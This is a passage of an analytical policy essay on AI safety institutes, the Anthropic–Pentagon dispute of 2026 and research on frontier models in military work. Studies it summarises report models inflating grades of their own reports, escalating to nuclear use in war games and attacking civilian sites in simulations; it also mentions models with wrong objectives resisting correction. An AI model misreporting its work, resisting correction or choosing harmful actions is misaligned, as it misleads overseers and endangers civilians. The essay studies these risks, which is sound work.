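The best evidence for developers' influence is the British press release, in which Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. The release included a quotation from Amodei about using Claude in government. It looks bad for a government to announce a partnership with a company alongside changes to the institute that tests the company's models. Responding to the new name, Khlaaf asked for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships" and warned that superficial checks could give AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready". However, a different government unit made the agreement, and nothing in it shows that Anthropic asked for the institute to change.

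Kraus does find industry pressure behind the wider retreat from AI safety, but mostly pressure against regulation. In 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former French minister who had co-founded the AI company Mistral, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". This was an ordinary kind of influence by developers, and it did not depend on warnings about catastrophe.

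A change of government explains more, especially in America, where Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office. In Britain, Labour had replaced the Conservatives since the institute opened, and it had reasons to please Washington. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a Politico article headlined "Britain dances to JD Vance's tune as it renames AI institute". That same week, Britain had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on ethical AI, complaining that it lacked "practical clarity". But officials could hardly have arranged a joint crime team and a partnership with a defense laboratory in the three days between Vance's speech and the renaming. The speech may have affected how Kyle presented the change more than its content.

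The British priorities also predated both governments' new slogans. Before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK government chose to focus on misuse and loss of control, and it considered bias and misinformation better suited to existing international forums. When it launched the institute, it promised to study "all the risks", including social harms. In 2025 the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security". The renaming therefore brought the institute closer to the summit's original agenda. People who worry mainly about catastrophe had little reason to object, and as Leicht pointed out, some safety advocates hoped security language would win over Republicans. They plausibly welcomed the narrower focus, but this isn't evidence that they asked for it.

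### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". He had postponed a signing expected in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Austin and Barsky (2026) called the order a "notable shift" for an administration that had favored a nearly hands-off approach.

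Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies would also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had until August 1 to design a voluntary process for developers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

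A participating developer lets the government assess its model and, if the model is covered, gives the government early access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose trusted partners to receive the model before its wider release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, while the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) puts them before the wider release. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, so the government cannot use it to make a developer wait.

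The agencies can build on CAISI's existing tests, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) trace back to the Biden administration. The administration that removed "safety" from the institute's name therefore came to rely on its work. Mondaq attributes the shift to the arrival of new frontier models. Officials seem to have responded to concrete evidence after resisting more abstract warnings, which supports one part of Khlaaf and Myers West's case. But the evidence was about a dangerous capability, which is what catastrophic-risk researchers had been telling governments to test for.

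Outsiders have little chance of checking the results because the benchmark is classified. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was also developing secret safety measures with companies. Lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc".

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to establish:

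1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

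This is roughly how large companies check their financial accounts. It adds to the voluntary tests because the auditor would examine how the company manages its models as well as what the models can do. But the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The administration set deadlines when its AI task force met the companies on December 3, according to a White House statement carried by CNA. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee should have met to review compliance. The statement says only that the companies "will aim" to meet the last of these deadlines.

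The White House was using "safety" approvingly again less than two years after Vance's speech, so politicians had not abandoned the word for good. But the division of labor that Starr wanted still does not exist. A company that hires an auditor to check it against its own standards is largely deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable.

### Do these checks cover military use?

The renamed institutes cover military use of AI only marginally. Khlaaf took Britain's partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to "frontier AI use within the defense and national security apparatus". But Kyle later wrote in a letter that the institute and the laboratory were assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, which presumably means what a model could help someone make. A British commander would learn little from that about whether a model could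 translate intercepted calls accurately.

The June order covers a model's cyber abilities before release. If the model behind the message summarizer is good at hacking, the National Security Agency may examine it closely without testing how well it handles Arabic. The White House accord is slightly more relevant, because a control that stops models from entering other people's networks could also protect a military customer. But published accounts of the accord do not mention military deployments, and none of its four layers checks a model's accuracy in a particular job.

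CAISI has the clearest opportunity to do more. Its task list includes working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out assessments, which could include testing a model on military work. But such testing isn't specifically on the list, and the evaluations CAISI leads are unclassified. A proper test of the summarizer would need real intercepted messages, which are almost certainly secret.

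## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude or lose its defense business. Anthropic refused. The Trump administration then tried to cut the company off from the whole government and its contractors, and OpenAI agreed to take on classified work the same day. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on the Pentagon's response. According to the co-option argument, developers used talk of safety to get into defense work. Anthropic's decision to risk its defense work over safety is hard to reconcile with that argument, though less so than it first appears.

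### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under a special version of Anthropic's usage policy that dropped some civilian restrictions but would still have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco gives this history in a March 26 order, which *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces in full. She found no sign that the Pentagon had minded the terms. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

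The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses", a standard under which the vendor adds no limits beyond those in the law. Anthropic agreed, with exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This was a large concession, because Anthropic's public policy also bans weapons work and battlefield management, and the company was apparently willing to waive those rules for the Pentagon.

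On January 9, Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In his AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also asked for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*. The rule applied to every vendor, so the Pentagon did not invent it to punish Anthropic.

The law leaves room for both of these uses. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its own rule on autonomous weapons.

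Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the department's demand "a simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. In a court declaration, Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon was right to object, because nobody should have to call a vendor during an attack. Lin read the same evidence as an offer to waive the limits when necessary. Anthropic denied wanting a role in operational decisions and said its limits applied to broad areas of use.

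### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Lin's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

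Anthropic said the Pentagon's last proposed wording "made virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Amodei publicly rejected the wording on February 26 and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3.

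In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might "poison" Claude's training data. Yet the day after the designation became final, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, according to Mondaq. The email suggests that he didn't really suspect Anthropic of sabotage.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently:

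| | Section 3252 | Section 4713, from a 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the appeals court majority |
| Court and winner | District court in California, Anthropic | D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon |

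Lin heard the challenge under the first law. In March she temporarily blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. She did not decide whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons, and everyone in the case agreed that the Pentagon could stop using it. She objected that the government had gone much further, apparently to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and answered "I don't know" when Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it.

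She also found that Michael's memo was based on a mistake about the technology. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the Pentagon did not dispute, that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once a contractor had installed it on a classified system.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, rejecting only its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim."

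The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's training Claude not to do certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function and treated the supplier's reasons as irrelevant. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

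The majority had some evidence for its worry. In *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the court found Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation that was under way. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had fixed the refusals and the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

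Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" must mean something underhanded, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same sentence. On the majority's reading, she warned, the government could label any contractor that enforces a contract term it dislikes. (The summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing the opposite, evidently because somebody dropped a "not".)

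### Can both rulings stand?

The two rulings can both be right about what the two laws mean, because Anthropic can lack the hostile intent that the first law requires and still do something that the second covers. Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had acted over a contract term. The courts reviewed different actions, which explains part of the difference. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, while Lin also reviewed a ban that would have stopped an arts agency from using Claude to design a website, which a dispute over weapons can't explain. But Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, and the courts explained his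 reasons differently. They also disagreed about whether he had to let Anthropic respond first.

In practice, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Contractors can still use it in other work, and civilian agencies can still use it too. The exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force after the August ruling, so Mondaq was too optimistic when it then told contractors that the law no longer required them to avoid Claude. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war.

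On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

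### What did OpenAI agree to?

OpenAI presented its agreement as stricter than Anthropic's. Its three "red lines" were the limits it restated in July, on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. The two companies also planned to enforce their limits differently:

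| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control" |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring"; from March 2, no deliberate surveillance of Americans |
| Where the model runs | Classified clouds run by contractors | In the cloud only, never on a weapon or other device in the field |
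| Control of safeguards after installation | Anthropic cannot change them alone | OpenAI runs and updates its own filters |
| Vendor's staff | No role in operational decisions | Cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop" |

Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to run a group of armed drones that hunt for rocket launchers in a stretch of desert. An officer chooses the area, launches the drones and is responsible for their use. The model then picks each target and orders each strike, and no human approves or oversees the individual attacks.

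Anthropic's limit would forbid this. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets, so a responsible officer at the start would not be enough. OpenAI's clause forbids it only if a law or policy requires human control in this case. Directive 3000.09 requires testing and senior approval for such weapons but does not ban them, so if the Pentagon approved these drones, the clause would probably allow OpenAI's model to run them.

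OpenAI says its models cannot be used this way because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and its agreement allows only cloud deployment. That seems too confident, since a model in a data center could send orders to drones for as long as the radio link held. OpenAI would then have to rely on its filters and staff to notice this use, and a request to identify vehicles in a photograph may look the same whether or not a person approves the strike.

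Anthropic's ban is clearer than OpenAI's arrangement but harder to enforce on a classified system that the company cannot access. OpenAI's filters could block a forbidden use before it does harm, but only if they recognize it. Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's arrangement works because officials redacted the oversight section of its contract.

The surveillance terms changed within days. Under the original wording, an agency could arguably have bought location records for a million American phones and used the model to profile their owners, as long as the purchase was lawful. The ban on deliberate surveillance with purchased data dates from March 2. It brings the contract close to Anthropic's limit, though the word "deliberate" leaves it arguable whether the ban protects Americans whose records turn up in a foreign investigation. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies,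 such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later, weaker rule would not loosen the contract's limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in the sentence requiring "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous systems, but gives no date in the clause about human control. The difference matters because Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June. The dated sentence is still a real system safety requirement, and if OpenAI's reading is right, it would bind the Pentagon to the 2023 testing rules.

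The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also applies to OpenAI. If training and possible updates make a supplier a risk, then OpenAI, which has "full discretion" over its safeguards, must be at least as risky. National Law Review warns that the ruling could cover any software company able to push an update. The Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of technical control it claimed to fear from Anthropic, which suggests that it cared more about whether a vendor had a written right to refuse. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

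### Evidence against the co-option argument

Anthropic's limits cost it money. According to Lin's March order, the company had expected public-sector sales to reach an annual rate of several hundred million dollars in 2026 and billions within five years. After the February announcements, the Treasury and several other agencies stopped using Claude or announced plans to, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. If the company had adopted safety language only to win government contracts, we would expect it to have given in when Hegseth spelled out the consequences of refusing.

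A skeptic could reply that the refusal was good publicity. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. The rise suggests that Anthropic could afford the loss, but it doesn't show that the dispute helped, since investors may have been excited about new models. Whether or not the dispute helped, Anthropic gave up defense money, which is what the strong version of the argument says it was after.

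As with the "minimal refusal rates" clause, the pressure to remove limits came from the customer. Anthropic asked for two restrictions, and the Pentagon threatened to ruin the company. Some employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

Anthropic's warnings about AI may have given it standing with security agencies (claim 2), but they did not protect it in the dispute, and its opponents eventually used them against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing the company's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. The Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos suggests that it valued the model's abilities rather than Anthropic's warnings.

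### Evidence for it

The dispute also shows how much military work Anthropic had already accepted. Claude had been on classified networks since 2024. In the statement refusing Hegseth's demand, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses, and wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He did not reject autonomous weapons on principle. He thought they might prove critical to national defense and had offered to help make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

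Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons would not have stopped the message summarizer, because the intercepted calls are foreign and an analyst chooses the target. OpenAI's red lines would probably allow it too. The dispute therefore never covered the use most like Khlaaf and Myers West's main example. This is good evidence for the weak version of their argument, that a company with a reputation for caution makes most military uses seem acceptable by refusing a few.

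Anthropic's refusal did little to slow the Pentagon. OpenAI signed the same day, and eight companies had classified-network agreements by May. A developer can keep its own model out of a weapon, but it cannot set the military's standard if a competitor will allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes".

### An argument about system safety

Amodei defended his limit on mass surveillance mainly on moral grounds, calling such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal. Anthropic also told the court that Claude might collect far more than its users intended and so break privacy laws by accident. On autonomous weapons, Amodei was mostly concerned about reliability, arguing that mistakes would put American troops and civilians at risk.

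The reliability argument is about system safety and doesn't depend on claims about superintelligence or extinction. Amodei gave no failure rate, and Anthropic said it had never tested Claude for such weapons. A safety engineer wouldn't fault him for these gaps, because whoever wants to field a system has to prove it is safe, and a supplier with no evidence that its product is fit for a use should say so.

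But Anthropic applied this reasoning selectively. A model that helps compile a target list can also get the wrong people killed, and the company has published no evidence that Claude is reliable enough for this work. Anthropic could answer that an analyst checks the result, but that check also needs testing.

The Pentagon can also claim some support from Starr's division of labor. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". But Starr expected technologists to measure the risk first, and Hegseth made his threat in response to a supplier's warning that its product was not ready.

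Judges Katsas and Rao, who later ruled for the Pentagon, also doubted the model's reliability. At a hearing in May, Katsas called Claude "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions apply to every frontier model. The Pentagon cited Claude's unpredictability as a reason to remove it, then moved the same classified work to ChatGPT and Grok without publishing any evidence that they were more predictable.

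## What is known about how frontier models perform in military work?

Khlaaf and Myers West warn that AI's poor performance could lead the military to make mistakes with "deadly" consequences. Most of the public evidence on this comes from experiments, where researchers can count a model's errors but nobody gets hurt. When people are hurt in real wars, outsiders can rarely tell what a model contributed.

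### War games

In a typical experiment, a language model runs an imaginary country during a crisis, and researchers score how aggressive its choices are. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an early example from 2024, in which Rivera and colleagues put five models through a simulated 14-day crisis. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes.

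Newer models have produced more dramatic results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something to the opponent.

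The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's figure for all-out war is misleading because both of its all-out wars were accidents. Payne's program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate the confusion of war. Payne calls the two wars choices in a few footnotes, but he explains the accidents at length in the main text. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games, so they may also account for some of the tactical strikes.

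GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This difference should worry a safety engineer more than the averages do, because the model would have seemed cautious to anyone who tested it only without a deadline. Payne admits he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them.

Payne also calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". Some prompts told a leader that the opportunity might not come again, and the rules rewarded taking territory. A model that fires nuclear weapons to win such a game would not necessarily recommend them to a staff officer. The games had no human players, so they don't show whether people given the same instructions would have been more restrained.

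Models looked much less warlike when they only had to answer questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. Some of the team work for Scale AI, a defense contractor. In the 76 crisis scenarios, models chose among five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use itself in under 2%.

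The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the options, and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked a model only once would not see that its answer could change. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), though Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may reflect their real nuclear policies.

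### Can users control escalation?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is premature. They reran part of Rivera's war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored its actions from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear ones. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, reduced the average score by 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words of instructions to think about de-escalation before acting reduced it by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions.

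This is useful evidence that setup matters. Temperature may also explain some of the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found, because they used the highest of the three temperatures that Elbaum and Panter tried. But Elbaum and Panter tested one model, ten times per setting, and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other goals, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

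Prompt wording can presumably make a model more escalatory as well as less. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek. Assurance for a planning tool would therefore have to cover its instructions and settings as well as the model, and be repeated when an officer changed them.

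*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models matched the students' choices in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round ones. The comparison doesn't show whose choices were better, and students are a poor substitute for generals. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive.

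### Intelligence reports and targets

War games are little help in judging the message summarizer, whose job is to report accurately what someone said. The closest published tests concern written reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a 2026 review of research on intelligence from public sources, distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence and concludes that models can already do the drafting. One system got 96% of its citations right, so a report with 25 citations would still have one bad one on average. But no study in the review demonstrated a system that fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes tracing every claim to a source, showing where sources disagree and stating how confident the reader should be.

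Models are also unreliable at grading their own reports. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), a study of reports for peacebuilding work, human experts gave GPT-written reports 62% of the available points for relevance and completeness, while GPT gave its own reports 100%. A military unit that relied on a model's self-grading could conclude that the system was flawless. Neither work measured errors in translating intercepted speech, which are the most dangerous errors the summarizer could make.

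*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets models choose in 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In every run, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it picked three actions per country from a list of 30 that included attacks on a hospital, a refugee camp and other civilian sites. Gemini 2.5 attacked at least one civilian site in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA 3.1 in 66.7%.

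LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run of up to 252 actions, or about 1.4% of its actions. An army would probably not keep a human planner who proposed bombing a civilian site once in every 70 suggestions. The models differed widely, so a buyer's choice of model could affect how many civilians die.

Drinkall tested whether a model would knowingly attack a civilian site. The summarizer might instead misidentify someone and give an analyst a convincing reason to attack him. Drinkall's three models are now old. The models in these experiments were publicly available versions, and those on classified networks may behave better or worse.

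### Claude in the war with Iran

The best-known reports of a frontier model being used in combat concern the American campaign against Iran, which began hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Sources differ on how much is known.

Officials have confirmed a general role for AI. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI helped to sift through vast amounts of data and could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", but that humans would always decide what to shoot. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven combined radar, drone and satellite images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Michael later said that the military had moved Maven off Claude, which confirms that Claude had been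 part of it. In these statements, none of the three men described what Claude did in Maven.

The more specific claims come from press reports. Business Standard, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Claude identified potential targets and helped analyze intelligence and simulate combat. The Washington Post reported that Claude was embedded in Maven. Three unnamed people told the Post that Maven was suggesting and prioritizing targets in real time, according to The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*.

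Other accounts rely on inference. The Soufan Center (2026) thought it "highly likely" that analysts used Claude to find patterns and provide guidance for the operation, because Maven can incorporate other companies' products. It also treated a Wall Street Journal report as confirmation that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, but that report is not official confirmation.

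Reports can easily attribute Maven's results to Claude. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) says Claude itself "helped" strike them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude was one part of a much larger system. "Helped" could mean that Claude ranked the targets or only that it summarized some documents about them.

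The military struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association. The White House defended every one of them as a lawful choice of target. Several news outlets, including The New York Times, reported that the campaign had also destroyed civilian sites, and some critics thought the military had relied too much on AI. The destruction alone isn't evidence that a model made a mistake, because an old map, a stray missile or a commander's deliberate decision could cause the same damage.

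RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that commentators also compared Iran with Gaza, where Israel used AI for targeting. But "AI" covers many kinds of software, and an error in one targeting program is not evidence about a language model. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a more relevant case, the translation of intercepted calls. Showing that these translations did damage would require knowing how often they were wrong and how often analysts acted on the wrong ones.

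### Automation bias

People do not reliably notice a machine's mistakes, which makes Cooper's assurance that humans decide what to shoot less comforting. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could tell it is wrong. An analyst who has checked 500 summaries against the original calls and found them all accurate will naturally wonder whether he needs to keep checking.

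A better model can therefore make the whole system worse. In the summarizer example, the model errs once in 1,000 messages and analysts catch nine out of ten errors, so one error in 10,000 messages gets through. Suppose an improved model errs half as often, but the analysts trust it more and catch only half its errors. One error in 4,000 messages would then get through.

People may have checked the targets in the Iran campaign despite its pace. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours of work, which a team could finish in a day with seven people on duty at all times. Planners had presumably studied many of the first day's targets before the war. But ten minutes may be enough only to read the file the software prepared, not to check the original recordings and images.

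The war games can't show how serious this problem is, because they tested models without a human decision-maker. Jensen and colleagues list interaction between people and models as one of the subjects that still need research.

### How errors compound

Intelligence usually passes through several steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. Suppose one program transcribes and translates a phone call, a second summarizes it, and a third matches the speaker to a name on a list. If each step is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole chain is right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). About one result in seven is wrong, even though each program would do well if tested separately. For the chain to be right 99% of the time, each step would need to be right about 99.7% of the time. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any military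 system.

Errors in a real chain are probably not independent. If the same bad recordings cause errors in all three programs, the whole chain could be right as much as 95% of the time. If no two programs make a mistake on the same call, the figure drops to 85%. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case in this example.

If two reports repeat the same faulty summary, an analyst or another model may also count them as two sources confirming each other. CNAS adds that errors are more likely to compound if a model has learned the wrong objective, because it may keep working toward that objective and resist correction, while an ordinary unreliable model may get the next step right.

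### Speed and fewer mistakes

The evidence that AI makes targeting faster is fairly good. According to CSIS, 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven, and Cooper described a similar gain. But the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and earlier planning, so it doesn't measure how much of the increase came from the software, or from Claude in particular.

Officials have also claimed that AI will improve accuracy. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said that AI could improve "the quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions, according to Drinkall. This is plausible, since software that combines several sources might notice a school beside an arms depot that a tired analyst would miss. Faster analysis could also give people more time to check targets, if commanders don't use the time to add more. But Hicks was making a prediction,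 and the White House's statement that every target in Iran was legitimate contains no comparison with earlier wars.

More accurate targeting might not reduce civilian deaths. An army that strikes 100 targets a day with a 2% error rate makes two mistakes a day. If new software cuts the error rate to 0.5% but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day, it makes five. Supporters could fairly answer that a faster campaign may end sooner, so the comparison should cover the whole war. This comparison would require counts of wrong targets and civilian deaths with and without the software, adjusted for where the fighting took place.

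### What secrecy hides

When George Washington University published its tip sheet in early March, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude. In later statements, Michael did not say what analysts had asked it to do, how often it was wrong or how often they overruled it. Secrecy can hide successes as well as failures. If Claude warned an analyst that a building was a clinic and the military called off the strike, the public would probably never hear about it.

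Journalists can visit a bombed building and establish what it was. An inquiry into whether a model contributed to the decision to bomb it would need the analyst's requests, the model's answers, the exact version and settings, and a record of who checked the result. Outsiders don't know whether the military kept all of these.

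## Does it help when safety-focused developers take part?

Some developers warn about AI and still sell it to the Pentagon. They argue that a careful company does more good inside a military program than outside it. If they are right, their turn to defense work may have raised the standard of care, contrary to what Khlaaf and Myers West fear. Their case has four premises:

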